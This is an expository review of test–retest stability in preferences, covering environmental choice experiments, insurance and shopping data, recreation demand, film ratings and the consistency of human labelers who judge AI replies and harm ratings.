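A cleaner river has no market price, so governments often use surveys to estimate what it is worth to people. The simplest method is an open-ended question, such as "What is the most you would pay each year for this policy?" In a choice experiment, people see a series of cards, each describing several policies with different features and costs. One option usually keeps things as they are at no extra charge. People pick the option they like best on each card, or sometimes rank them all.

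Researchers analyse these choices by assuming that people give each feature a weight and choose the option with the highest total weight, apart from some random error. Dividing a feature's weight by the weight of one unit of money gives the average willingness to pay for it. In a German survey about wind farms (Liebe, Meyerhoff and Hartje, 2012, *Test–Retest Reliability of Choice Experiments in Environmental Valuation*), keeping turbines at least 1,500 metres from homes, instead of 750, had a weight of 0.416, and each euro added to the monthly electricity bill had a weight of −0.223. Average willingness to pay for the greater distance was therefore about 0.416/0.223, or €1.90 a month.

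A retest can show whether people make the same choices, whether the weights change, and whether average willingness to pay changes. One of these can change while another stays the same. For example, if people answer more carefully the second time, all the weights grow by the same proportion, because the model measures them relative to the random error, but willingness to pay doesn't change. Researchers usually allow for this when they test whether the weights have changed.

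Retest intervals range from two weeks in Mørkbak and Olsen's *A within-sample investigation of test–retest reliability in choice experiment surveys* to 24 months in Brouwer, Logar and Sheremet's *Choice Consistency and Preference Stability in Test-Retests* (2017), which also included a retest at 6 months.

| Study | Subject | Interval | Identical answers | Did the weights change? | Did average values change? |
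|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mørkbak and Olsen | Apples | 2 weeks | 79% of choices | Not significantly | Not significantly |
| Matthews and colleagues | Beach management | 3 and 6 months | 29% and 26% of ranks | Yes | Yes |
| Liebe and colleagues | Wind farms | 11 months | 59% of choices | Yes | One of eight |
| Brouwer and colleagues | Water pollution | 6 and 24 months | 63% and 59% of choices | Mostly not significantly | Yes |

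The percentages in the fourth column are not directly comparable. Matthews and colleagues asked New Zealanders to rank six options for the beaches of the Coromandel Peninsula, so people answering at random would repeat their first choice only 17% of the time. The actual figure was 42%, and about half of all ranks moved by no more than one place.

Mørkbak and Olsen found the most stability, but the short interval may not be the reason. Their 25 participants in Copenhagen chose between bags of apples, a familiar product, and had to use money from the researchers to buy the bag they had chosen on one randomly drawn card. With so few people, moderate changes in the weights could also have gone unnoticed. Correcting for the 45% agreement expected by chance gives a kappa of 0.62, compared with 0.38 for Liebe and colleagues' 172 participants.

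Some changes of answer matter less than others. In the wind-farm survey, many people who changed their answer switched between two programmes that both cost money. Liebe and colleagues' figures imply that people made the same decision about whether to pay 75% of the time.

Much of the inconsistency also appears almost immediately. Brouwer and colleagues showed 250 people in Switzerland the same card twice in one survey, and 80% gave the same answer both times. Agreement was 63% after six months and 59% after two years. Disagreement was therefore already 20% within the first survey, then rose by 17 percentage points over the next six months and by only 4 over the following year and a half. If people's preferences had drifted steadily, the longest interval should have added the most disagreement.

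### When weights and values disagree

Liebe and colleagues found that the weights changed even after allowing for different amounts of error, but only one of the eight average values changed significantly. The amount people would pay to keep turbines 1,500 metres away fell from €1.90 to €0.93 a month. Eight independent tests at the usual 5% threshold have about a one-in-three chance of producing at least one false positive, so this drop may be due to chance. The 2008 financial crisis happened between the two surveys, but people who felt affected by it did not answer noticeably differently.

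Brouwer and colleagues found nearly the reverse when they asked people about removing traces of medicines and other chemicals from wastewater. Over two years the weights did not change significantly, but average willingness to pay did. People seemed to become more sensitive to price. Willingness to pay is a ratio with the weight on money as its denominator, so a modest change in that weight can shift every value, even if a test of all the weights together does not detect it.

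The evidence that average values changed is weaker than it looks from the significance tests. Among the 131 people who answered all three surveys, the value of the policy fell from 103 to 77 Swiss francs a year over the first six months. Among all 304 people who answered the first two surveys, including those 131, it rose from 106 to 141 francs. A real change in public opinion should not reverse direction depending on who later answered a third survey.

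Matthews and colleagues' value estimates also changed a great deal. The average value of restoring the dunes went from 88 to 32 to 61 New Zealand dollars a year, and the average value of building a seawall went from 50 to 10 to 14. The 387 people who completed all three surveys still valued dunes above seawalls every time, and always disliked development on the headland. Such results can help a council choose between dunes and a seawall, but are much less useful for deciding whether either is worth the cost.

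Answers did not become steadier with practice. The share of ranks that stayed the same was 29% between the first and second surveys and 28% between the second and third. This fits constructed preferences better than discovered ones, although participants never experienced the consequences of their choices, and Plott considered that experience necessary for discovery.

People who said they were sure of their first answers were more likely to repeat them, and their weights did not change significantly once Matthews and colleagues allowed for error. But with only 180 such people, changes were harder to detect. The average value these people placed on a seawall still fell from $78 to $16.

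### Comparing format and time in the same survey

Brouwer and colleagues' survey allows the most direct comparison for a public good, because it used both choice cards and an open-ended question to ask about the same policy. The open-ended question normally came after the choice cards, but about half of the participants in the third survey received it first.

| What changed | Average willingness to pay (francs per year) | Difference |
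|---|---|---|
| Two years passed, open-ended question | 103 to 84 | −18% |
| Two years passed, choice experiment | 103 to 87 | −15% |
| Open-ended question came before the cards instead of after | 95 to 157 | +65% |

Moving one question within the survey changed the answers much more than a gap of two years did. The likely reason is anchoring, as with the bets. People who had just seen the cards gave open-ended answers close to the price of the option they had chosen on the last card. No card had a price above 150 francs, but people who had not just seen the cards gave an average answer of 157.

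Brouwer and colleagues conclude that the open-ended values were stable and those from the choice experiment were not, because only the latter changed significantly. However, the declines were similar, and the open-ended figures come from just 69 people, which makes a significant result harder to obtain. The two formats gave closely matching values in the first survey, at 103 francs each, but the open-ended question came after the cards, which had probably influenced the answers, so the match does not show that format was unimportant.

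This comparison is also limited because the researchers varied the order only in the third survey, after everyone had seen the cards in at least one earlier round. The comparison uses averages, so it cannot show whether the people who would pay most in one format would also pay most in the other.

The evidence from Matthews and colleagues' survey is more mixed. In all three rounds, people favoured options further to the left of the card. Being in the leftmost position rather than the last was worth about 63, 19 and 31 dollars in the three surveys, or between half and three-quarters of the value of restoring the dunes. Repeating the survey over six months did not remove this bias. But the value of restoring the dunes fell by 56 dollars between the first two surveys, and opposition to headland development grew by 79 dollars between the second and third. These changes over time were at least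 as large as the effect of position, although all of these estimates are imprecise.

The other two surveys, by Liebe and colleagues and by Mørkbak and Olsen, cannot settle the question because each used a single format. Comparing their results with those of earlier open-ended surveys also helps little. Liebe and colleagues describe a 2004 review by Jorgensen and colleagues in which the reliability of willingness-to-pay answers ranged from 0.30 to 0.95, with no clear link to study design. The surveys differed in their subjects, participants and intervals as well as in their questions.

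A better study would give the same people both formats on both occasions and vary the order each time. Until such a study is done, someone who retests a survey with identical wording should not assume that the answers would stay the same if the wording changed. The same caution applies to AI labelers, whose ratings of harm also depend on the wording.

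## How stable is behaviour outside the laboratory?

In ordinary life, the options, prices and defaults people face can affect their choices, much as a question's wording can affect their answers. These often stay much the same from year to year, and so does what people do. But people can repeat a choice without having a lasting preference for it, or choose differently because the price has changed even though their preference has not.

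Suppose three households each have a 5% chance of making an insurance claim in any year. Each can pay an extra premium to lower its deductible (the part of a claim it pays itself) by $500, which is worth $25 a year on average. The extra premium is $20 in the first year and $60 in the second.

| Household | First year, $20 | Second year, $60 | The most it would pay, if its preference is constant |
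|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's | Buys | Buys | At least $60 |
| Ben's | Buys | Declines | Between $20 and $60 |
| Carla's | Declines | Buys | No amount fits |

Constant preferences can explain both why Ben's household changed its behaviour and why Anna's did not. Only Carla's household must have changed its preferences or made a mistake. If Anna's policy renewed automatically and she never opened the letter, her second purchase is no evidence of what she would pay.

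### One person, several kinds of insurance

In 2011 Levon Barseghyan, Jeffrey Prince and Joshua Teitelbaum compared households' deductible choices in car and home insurance and rejected the hypothesis that a household is equally averse to risk in both. *How General Are Risk Preferences* (Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2012) points out that such a test relies on assumptions about what people know and expect. A family that overestimates its chance of a burglary will seem more cautious about its home than its car, even if its attitude to risk is the same.

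Einav and colleagues therefore tested the weaker claim that people who take less risk than their colleagues in one area also take less in others. They studied the aluminium producer Alcoa, which introduced new benefits in 2004 and required its American employees to make new choices in many areas. Just under 13,000 employees made six choices: five about insurance for health care, prescription drugs, dental care, short-term disability and long-term disability, and one about how to invest their contributions to a 401(k), an American workplace pension account.

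The employees' choices were positively related across all six areas. An employee's other insurance choices predicted a given insurance choice about four times as well as detailed demographic data did. Pension investments predicted insurance choices much less well, though better among employees who were older, earned more or seemed more financially sophisticated.

Einav and colleagues also found that a single attitude to risk could explain the choices of just over 30% of employees, even when they let the general level of caution differ between areas by the same amount for everyone. This is an upper limit on how many were truly consistent, because each option suits a range of attitudes and some people will fit by chance.

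The insurance choices may also have been consistent with one another partly because of their format. Employees made them all in the same enrolment period, so someone who simply ticked the most comprehensive option each time would look consistently cautious. The pension decision was presented differently and was about investing, which could partly explain why it was less consistent with the others.

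Stability also depends on the amount at stake. Barseghyan, Teitelbaum and Xu (2018) compared households' deductibles on three kinds of property insurance with their limits on two kinds of liability insurance, which pays when the household harms someone else. Households' ranking from most to least cautious held across choices with similar stakes but not across choices with very different stakes. Differences in wealth and access to credit did not seem to explain this. A household that insures against every small loss may therefore still risk a large uninsured one.

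Some researchers assume stability instead of testing it. Barseghyan, Molinari and Teitelbaum (2016), in *Inference under stability of risk preferences*, use three deductible choices to calculate a range of possible preferences for each household, much like the last column of the table above. If Ben's car insurance choice implies that he would pay between $20 and $60 and his home insurance choice implies between $40 and $90, assuming a single preference narrows the range to between $40 and $60. The narrower range helps predict what Ben will buy, but citing it as evidence that his preference is stable would be circular.

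### Testing shopping baskets for contradictions

Insurance studies mostly compare different choices made at about the same time. Shopping records are closer to a retest because the same household buys food every week, often at different prices. Economists can check whether any single ranking of baskets would explain all of a household's purchases, without assuming what the ranking is.

Suppose a household buys only coffee and tea:

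| | Price of coffee | Price of tea | Coffee bought | Tea bought | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $3 | $2 | 4 | 1 | $14 |
| Week 2 | $2 | $3 | 1 | 4 | $14 |

In week 1, the household could have bought the basket with more tea for only $11 but chose the coffee basket, so it seems to prefer the coffee basket. In week 2, it could have bought the coffee basket for $11 but chose the tea basket, so no single ranking fits both weeks.

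The household paid $28 for two baskets that a trader could have bought for $22 by buying each one in the other week. The $6 difference, 21% of what the household spent, measures how serious the contradiction is. Federico Echenique, Sangmok Lee and Matthew Shum introduced this measure, the money pump index, in 2011 and applied it to households' food purchases. They found many contradictions, but most were not severe. In 2016, Mark Dean and Daniel Martin proposed measuring the minimum cost of discarding enough inferences to remove every contradiction. Here, discarding either week's inference is enough, at a cost of $3, or 11% of spending.

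A contradiction does not prove that the household's preferences changed, since it may have had coffee left over from week 1 or guests who drink tea. Passing the test can be even weaker evidence that preferences were stable. If prices stay the same and the household spends $14 one week and $20 the next, it could not have afforded the second basket in the first week, so the two purchases cannot contradict each other, whatever it buys. A household can therefore switch entirely from coffee to tea as its income rises and still pass.

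### Trips to the lakes of Iowa

Researchers can use outdoor recreation to compare, over several years, what people do with what they say they will do. In the Iowa Lakes Project, Herriges, Kling and Downing set out to survey the same households for four years about the trips they took and the trips they expected to take (*Valuing Water Quality Through Recreational Uses in Iowa*). They linked the answers to measurements of water quality at 132 lakes. They also asked what people knew and thought about the lakes, and how they would respond to changes in the water.

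The 2004 survey, for instance, asked for three sets of figures:

- the trips people had taken to each lake that year;
- the trips they expected to take in 2005 if the lakes stayed as they were;
- the trips they would take in 2005 if some of the lakes were cleaner.

Questions like the last are known as contingent behaviour questions. They are stated preferences about conduct, not about money.

To infer preferences from trips, economists treat the cost of travel as the price of a visit. A common formula adds the cost of driving both ways to the value of the travel time, with each hour valued at a third of the person's hourly wage. Suppose a lake is 60 kilometres and one hour away, driving costs $0.30 per kilometre, and the visitor earns $30 an hour. A visit then costs $36 for the driving and $20 for the time, or $56 in total. If she chooses this lake over a similar but dirtier one that would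 have cost her $20, she has given up $36 for cleaner water.

*Convergent Validity and the Time Consistency of Preferences* (Yi and Herriges, 2017) used the Iowa data to test whether people's responses to the lakes' features were consistent from year to year and between actual and stated trips. *Temporal Reliability of Contingent Behavior Trip Data in Kuhn-Tucker Recreation Demand Models* (Xie and Adamowicz, 2022) reports that the estimates from actual trips agreed between two consecutive years.

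Welfare estimates agreed less well over a longer period. In *Temporal Reliability of Welfare Estimates from Revealed Preferences*, Ji, Keiser and Kling (2020) used data on five years of actual trips by Iowa households. The estimated value of improving water quality was not stable across all the years. The estimated loss from closing a lake was often more stable.

This difference probably reflects measurement more than taste. The loss from closing a lake depends mainly on how often people go there and how far away the alternatives are, both of which trip records show fairly directly. The value of clean water is harder to isolate, because a clean lake may also have a better beach or a boat ramp. Economists can give each lake its own constant in the model to absorb whatever makes it attractive every year. They must then estimate the effect of water quality from changes in the water over time,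 which may be small, or from the hypothetical questions.

Xie and Adamowicz report that results on stability, including those that combine actual and stated trips, vary with the interval between surveys, the kind of data and whether the model includes such constants. The Iowa research therefore does not simply show that plans match behaviour. At Mount Jaizkibel, a natural area in Spain's Basque Country, people's past visits were inconsistent with the future trips they said they intended to make, even though the question was about trips under unchanged conditions.

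Lloyd-Smith and Zawojska (2024), in *How stable and predictable are welfare estimates using recreation demand models*, note that researchers have tested values inferred from actual trips for stability less often than values from other methods. In the published version (2025), they find that two years of data predict later values much better than one year does, while further years add little. Recent years also predict better than distant ones. Noise alone could explain why further years add little, since by the Spearman–Brown formula each one adds less reliability than the last. But noise would not make recent years more useful, so people's tastes or circumstances must also change over time.

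### Three years of hunters' stated plans

Xie and Adamowicz tested stated trips separately, with surveys of deer hunters in Alberta in 2018, 2019 and 2020. Chronic wasting disease, a fatal infection, was spreading among the deer, and the provincial government wanted hunters to kill more of them in infected areas. The surveys described possible incentives, such as an extra hunting tag, a gift card, or a longer season in October or December. Hunters said how many trips they would have taken to each area in the previous season if the incentive had existed.

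Each survey drew a new sample, with 636, 330 and 873 usable respondents. The study therefore tests whether the average hunter's stated plans are stable, not whether individual hunters would repeat their answers. The two can differ, as they did among the Boston taxpayers in Meier and Sprenger's study.

In all three years, extra tags were the most popular incentive, followed by gift cards, the December season and the October season. More than half of the model's coefficients, which represent hunters' preferences, did not differ significantly between any two years. However, a joint test rejected the hypothesis that all the coefficients had stayed the same.

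Xie and Adamowicz also estimated how much hunters would lose per trip if an area closed. For each of 72 areas, they compared the three years' estimates in pairs.

| | Same in every comparison | Different in every comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per hunter who would visit the area, stated trips only | 71% of areas | 1.4% of areas |
| Loss per hunter who would visit the area, stated and actual trips | 61% of areas | Not given |

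The 71% is better than it looks, because at the 10% significance threshold, chance alone would make roughly a quarter of the areas fail at least one of three comparisons even if nothing had changed. But many estimates were imprecise, so real changes could have gone unnoticed. In areas where the disease was common, the average loss ranged from $42 to $130 a trip, with uncertainty intervals spanning $10 to $241.

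Adding actual trips made the values slightly less stable. This is weak evidence that plans are steadier than behaviour, because more data also makes it easier to detect a difference. Before asking about hypothetical trips, the survey also reminded hunters of the trips they had taken, so many probably started from the real number and adjusted it. Stated plans can therefore be stable partly because behaviour is.

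### Why people repeat themselves without a lasting preference

About a quarter of the Alcoa employees changed how they invested their pension contributions during a given year. Contributions went in automatically every pay period, so many of the others may not have thought about their choices since they joined the company, even though those choices would look stable in a retest. Einav and colleagues call such choices "stale" and focused on 2004 because the new benefits forced employees to make fresh ones.

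In *Nudging people with better information may actually hurt health insurance markets*, Handel (2014) describes his 2013 study of 8,000 employees at one company. One year, the company changed its health insurance plans and required everyone to choose one. In later years, employees who did nothing kept their plan, even though prices had changed. Handel estimated that people lost more than $2,000 a year by not adjusting their choice.

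Suppose an economist did not know about the default. Someone picks plan A when it costs her $500 less than plan B, counting premiums and likely medical bills. The next year, plan A costs $2,000 more than plan B, and she stays in it. If the economist reads this as a decision, he will conclude that she values plan A at least $2,000 more than plan B. But she may never have compared the two plans again after her first choice.

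In California's health insurance marketplace between 2014 and 2018, inattention and hassle accounted for nearly all of people's tendency to stay in their plans, and attachment to particular doctors and hospitals for very little. Wanting to keep a doctor would be a good reason to stay in a plan. A dislike of paperwork may also be a real and lasting preference, but it would keep people in any plan they started with.

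Handel also found that if better information made people less inert, the market would unravel and few would choose comprehensive coverage. Healthier members typically leave first when this happens, which raises the price for those who remain and drives out more of them. The steady demand for comprehensive plans at this company therefore depended partly on people not reconsidering their choices.

Habit is harder to detect than a default because the person acts each time. Economists speak of *state dependence* when having done something makes a person more likely to do it again. For example, a family that went to a lake last summer knows the road and may have bought a boat. Two hypothetical towns illustrate how this differs from a lasting taste. In both, half the people visit a lake each year. In the first, half the residents like lakes and have a 90% chance of going each year, while the rest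 have a 10% chance. In the second, everyone has the same tastes, and each person has an 82% chance of doing what they did last year.

| Years between observations | Same behaviour, lasting tastes | Same behaviour, habit only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 82% |
| 2 | 82% | 70% |
| 5 | 82% | 55% |
| 10 | 82% | 51% |

The towns look identical after one year. Longer records separate them, but a town where tastes gradually drifted could show the same decline as the town with only habits. An interruption, such as the lake closing for one summer, would be more informative, because people with lasting tastes should return at the old rate, while people with only a habit might not.

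In *Three studies on environmental valuation*, Yi looked for state dependence in the Iowa records, using a method that separates it from lasting differences between people. The model allowed past trips to affect whether people went to a lake at all, but not which lake they chose. Yi's simulations show that ignoring or mishandling state dependence biases the estimated value of an environmental policy. Addiction is an extreme case of state dependence, and may be one reason reports of smoking repeat so well.

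Even without habit or a default, people will repeat their choices if they have no reason or chance to change them. A hunter who lives beside one hunting area and four hours from the next will go to the nearer one every year, whether he loves it or barely tolerates it. His record would become informative about his preferences only if a closer area opened or the road to his usual one closed.

### Rating the same film twice

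Recommender systems, which suggest films or products, learn from users' ratings and often treat them as a correct record of taste. Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver (2009), in *I Like It... I Like It Not*, tested this assumption by having people rate the same films three times. The root mean square error between two ratings of the same film (the square root of the average squared difference) ranged from 0.56 to 0.82 stars, depending on the comparison.

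At the lower figure, at most 31% of those ratings can have changed. Its square, 0.31, is the mean squared difference, and on a scale of whole stars each changed rating adds at least 1 to the sum of squared differences. The share is smaller if some ratings moved by two stars or more. At the higher figure, the limit is 67%.

Such noise also limits how accurately anyone can predict a rating, which researchers call the magic barrier. In the true-score model, the difference between two ratings contains two errors, so its variance is twice that of a single rating's error. Dividing 0.56 and 0.82 by √2 gives single-rating errors of about 0.39 and 0.58 stars. Even with perfect knowledge of everyone's true opinions, predictions of their next ratings would have root-mean-square errors of that size.

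For comparison, the 2009 winners of the Netflix Prize, a public contest to predict film ratings, had an error of about 0.86 stars. If Netflix customers were as noisy as the people in the re-rating experiment, between about a fifth and just under half of the winners' squared error was unavoidable. The rest would have come from not knowing people's tastes well enough, and better algorithms could have reduced it.

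In a separate paper, Amatriain, Pujol and colleagues (2009) asked users to rate films again and used the second ratings to remove noise from the first, which made predictions significantly more accurate. Re-rating everything is impractical, so they also studied the gains from repeating only some of the ratings.

Clicks and viewing are harder to retest. Few people watch the same film twice in a month, and those who do are choosing a film they already know. A researcher can instead check whether someone keeps watching the same kind of film, but what people watch depends on what the service puts at the top of the screen. A viewer who watches crime dramas all year may love them, or may just be watching whatever the service plays next. To compare the stability of viewing with that of ratings, researchers would have to randomly vary what the service offers on both occasions and ask the same viewers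 for ratings each time.

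## How often do AI feedback labelers repeat their own judgments?

Labelers nearly always repeat a judgment when one option is clearly better. When the options are close, the same person gives a different answer the second time in roughly a fifth to a third of cases, even within days. Few researchers have deliberately shown labelers the same item twice, and some of the most alarming figures come from data with hardly any true repeats.

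### Choices with nothing at stake

Labelers' choices normally count as stated preferences, but Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, call their participants' answers revealed preferences, although everyone earned $12 an hour whatever they chose. Participants chose which of two patients should get a kidney. Even a real decision of this kind would affect the patients, not the person choosing.

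*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "contextual preferences", rather than "revealed preferences", for people's ratings of replies in a live conversation. These ratings are a borderline case between stated and revealed preferences because the first rating had a small consequence for participants. Up to four language models replied to a participant's first message, and the model the participant rated highest answered the rest of the conversation.

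### Who should get the kidney?

The most thorough retests ask people which of two patients should get a kidney. Developers could train an allocation system on the answers. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked this question in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two experiments, each session contained 60 pairs of fictional patients, who differed in features such as the years of life they would gain and how long they had waited. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, and the researchers shuffled the patients' positions and the order of the features to make the repeats harder to recognize. Of the 82 people who took part, 52 answered enough questions to be included in the analysis.

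For each repeated pair, the researchers calculated how often each person gave their own most frequent answer. On three easy pairs, where almost everyone favoured the same patient, the average was at least 99%. On three hard pairs it was 86% to 88%, and individuals ranged from 50% to 100%. Only five of the 52 people gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

Accidental clicks probably explain little of this inconsistency, because people had to confirm each choice and went back to change it less than 2% of the time. Haste is also an unlikely explanation, because on the hard pairs people spent longer on the answers that departed from their usual choice. On one pair, they averaged 13.7 seconds for those answers instead of 9.1. People were less consistent when the two patients were nearly equal on the features they cared about. Participants in lottery experiments are also less consistent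 when neither option is clearly better.

Keswani and colleagues, who include most of the same researchers, ran a larger version. They recruited 1,410 people, of whom 404 passed every attention check and completed at least three of the five sessions. Patients now differed in up to eight features, including their drinking, criminal record and number of dependent children. The six repeated pairs had three levels of difficulty:

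- In the two easiest pairs, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other.
- In the next two, two features favoured each patient and the other four were equal.
- In the last two, four features favoured each patient.

Participants gave a different answer from their usual one 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair. They were most consistent on the two easiest pairs.

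These percentages make people seem more consistent than they are. Suppose a participant sees a pair ten times and picks patient A eight times. She departs from her usual answer 20% of the time, but two of her ten answers picked at random will differ 36% of the time. Someone who tossed a coin for all ten answers would depart from the usual one only about 38% of the time, because the usual answer is whichever came up more often. An average of 20% is therefore more than halfway from perfect consistency to random answering.

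People changed their answers more often when they found a pair difficult, weighed many features or took a long time to decide. Keswani and colleagues argue from this that the changes are not just random noise, but random error alone would produce at least the link with difficulty, as it can in choices between lotteries.

### Did the participants change their minds?

To look for real changes, Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to each person's 60 answers in each session, estimating how much weight the person gave to each feature. They then checked how often the models from two sessions predicted the same choices between new patients, correcting for chance much as Cohen's kappa does. Agreement fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (a correlation of −0.12).

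They divided participants at the median on two measures, how consistently people answered the repeated pairs and how well their models agreed across sessions. This produced four groups:

| Group | People | Answers to repeated pairs | Models across sessions | Pattern over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 147 | More stable | More stable | Relied on few features, and on fewer over time |
| 2 | 49 | More stable | Less stable | Started with more features, then relied on fewer |
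| 3 | 55 | Less stable | More stable | Used many features throughout |
| 4 | 153 | Less stable | Less stable | Used many features, with changing weights |

A split at the median puts about half of the people on each side, so the group sizes do not show how many people are unstable. The models also contain considerable error, because 60 answers are not many for estimating the weights. Boerstler and colleagues measured this error by simulating people whose rules stayed fixed across sessions. Models fitted to different sessions of the same simulated person agreed on 89% of choices, compared with 83% for real people. Most of the apparent change in people's rules would therefore arise even if nobody had changed. The six-point difference between simulated and real people could come from noisy answers as well as from changes in what people valued.

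Another problem with the evidence that group 4 kept changing its weights is that Keswani and colleagues measured the change as a running total of squared differences between consecutive sessions, which can never fall. Its strong correlation with the session number (0.74) was therefore to be expected even if the differences were only estimation error.

Instability also made people harder to predict. The researchers trained a small neural network for each person on 80% of their answers and tested it on the rest. The error rate averaged 16 percentage points higher in group 4 than in group 1. A single language model trained on everyone's answers showed a gap of only 5 points, but it did worse than the personal models in every group. Some gap was inevitable, because noise limits predictions of people's choices just as it limits predictions of film ratings.

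A test by Keswani and colleagues gives better evidence of real change. They trained each personal model on one session and tested it on the later ones. For group 4, errors increased with distance from the training session in three of four cases, and the fourth narrowly missed statistical significance. If people's preferences were fixed and their answers equally noisy throughout, errors would not depend on distance. Some people's preferences may therefore have changed within two weeks, although growing carelessness in the later sessions could also have increased the errors.

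### Strong and slight preferences between chatbot replies

The three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* is closer to typical feedback work than comparing kidney patients is. Participants compared pairs of replies to questions from their own ChatGPT history. One reply in each pair could draw on personal details they had supplied. They could rate either reply as much better or slightly better, or rate the two as about the same. Ten participants repeated some of the comparisons.

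| First answer | Preferred the same reply again | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 74% | 60% to 84% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 59% | 41% to 74% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68% | 57% to 77% |

The intervals treat the 75 comparisons as independent, but they come from only ten people, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. The 15-point difference between strong and slight preferences has an interval from about −7 to 37 points, so this retest alone cannot show that labelers repeat strong preferences more often. The kidney experiments make this more likely, because people in them were more consistent when they had a clear favourite.

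Allowing ties affects how to interpret the 68%. People chose "about the same" in 18% of the judgments in the main dataset, and switching to that answer on the retest counted as a mismatch. If the second answers had been unrelated to the first, about 41% would have matched, compared with 50% in a forced choice. Some of the 24 mismatches may also be changes from a slight preference to none, which are smaller than reversals.

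It is unclear whether ordinary labelers would do better or worse. The researchers chose pairs of replies that differed substantially, which should make judgments easier to repeat than in a dataset full of similar replies. Participants also judged answers to questions they had once wanted answered, so they had more reason to care than a labeler reading a stranger's question.

After the retest, the researchers used only the strong preferences to develop and test their reward model, which left 291 of the 673 comparisons in which people had preferred one reply. These judgments are probably more repeatable, but they come only from cases where people felt strongly.

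### One greeting, three scores

Ghafouri and colleagues searched two existing datasets for repeated judgments. One was PRISM, in which 1,500 people talked with 21 language models. Participants rated each reply by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which Kirk and colleagues recorded as a score from 1 to 100 that participants couldn't see. Nobody had planned a retest, but the same person sometimes rated the same reply to the same message more than once.

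Some of these scores vary widely for the same reply. One person wrote "Hello", received the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and rated it 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 89 and then 15 to the same accurate explanation of a geocaching rule. The task took 70 minutes on average, so the differences probably don't reflect a lasting change in what people wanted from a chatbot.

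It is much harder to say how common such cases are. Ghafouri and colleagues counted two scores as inconsistent if the same person rated nearly identical material at least 15 points apart. By this standard, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) were inconsistent. But the replies were identical in only 65 of those 136 pairs. In the other 71, the person may have liked one reply better.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM labeler was inconsistent on 56% of the pairs they had rated. This is hard to reconcile with an overall rate of 20%, but much closer to the 55% found in a separate check of 43,933 pairs with similar prompts. That larger pool presumably contains many different replies to the same message, because PRISM participants were asked to compare up to four replies to their first message and two to each later one. If so, the 56% mostly reflects people distinguishing between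 replies, as Kirk and colleagues asked them to.

For a stricter test, Ghafouri and colleagues kept only the 44 inconsistent pairs in which the prompt, reply and model were identical. They classified 25 as non-attitudes of the kind Converse described and 14 as constructed preferences. Another four looked like mistakes, including one in which a person gave ratings of 47 and then 1 to a reply that merely repeated the user's message. The last pair seemed to reflect a genuine but unsettled view about whether an AI should agree with a political statement.

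These shares don't measure how many PRISM ratings are non-attitudes, because the researchers selected the 44 pairs for being inconsistent. To estimate how often people repeat their judgments, the researchers would also need to count the identical replies that received similar scores.

The classification also depends on the researchers' judgment of what people could plausibly care about. They classified all 18 cases of small talk as non-attitudes because they could not think of a preference that would explain different scores for a greeting. They acknowledge that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently, and that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce the same scores.

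PRISM's design suggests another explanation for some of the cases. In the opening round, people saw each reply beside those of other models, so the same greeting could look good in one conversation and dull in another. The highest-scoring model also continued the conversation. Someone who used the slider mainly to pick a model might give a greeting 100 in one conversation and 10 in another, even if they read it carefully both times.

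### Similar requests and different harm ratings

In the second dataset, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI system from 0 to 100, and each person rated each request only once. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore compared the same person's ratings within seven pairs of similar requests. In 240 of 673 comparisons (36%), the two ratings differed by at least 15 points.

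Many of these gaps reflect real differences in harm rather than inconsistency. To create the requests, Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each starting request, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, so similar requests can differ in harm by design. Ghafouri and colleagues themselves judged one request to be worse than the other in four of the seven pairs. In about 106 of the 240 gaps, people rated the worse request as more harmful, as they should have.

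The other three pairs are more informative, because the researchers considered the two requests equivalent.

| Subject of the requests | Average rating, first wording | Average rating, second wording | People whose ratings differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
| The education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |

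The reactor pair shows the clearest wording effect, with average ratings 15 points apart. One person rated the first version 100 and the second 0. The app pair's averages are almost equal, although more than a fifth of people rated its two versions very differently. These differences went in both directions and largely cancelled out, as random noise would. Researchers would also need to show people the same version twice to separate noise from the effect of wording.

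The requests may not be fully equivalent either. One app request specifies that the weaknesses should not be exploited, while the other asks for detailed steps, which could reasonably seem riskier. A single researcher made these judgments.

Ghafouri and colleagues also surveyed 15 people, who rated two of these pairs. Two people (about 13%) gave ratings at least 15 points apart for equivalent requests. The average rating shifted significantly for only one of the pairs.

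### Do inconsistent labelers change the verdict?

Ghafouri and colleagues claim that removing the most inconsistent labelers reverses the majority verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of the PluriHarms requests. But they use "inconsistent" in a different sense, based on how much a person's ratings vary across requests with the same theme, such as privacy or child harm. They divided this variation by the amount they would expect if they had grouped the same person's ratings at random.

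This measure can penalize careful labelers. A labeler looks perfectly consistent if she gives every request about guns a 90, but inconsistent if she sensibly gives 5 to a question about background checks and 95 to a request for help with smuggling.

It may also explain why the less consistent half of the labelers gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average. People who rate almost everything in a serious theme as very harmful will tend to have high averages and little variation within the theme, even if they would repeat their ratings no more reliably than anyone else. Ghafouri and colleagues instead conclude that inconsistency is biased towards permissive judgments.

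The 18.6% also seems to combine two results. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five labelers for each request and took the majority verdict. Compared with drawing from everyone, excluding the less consistent half of labelers changed 17 of 150 verdicts (11%), and excluding the more consistent half changed 11. Together these make 28, or 18.7%. Some verdicts would probably change with any random half of the labelers, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline requests.

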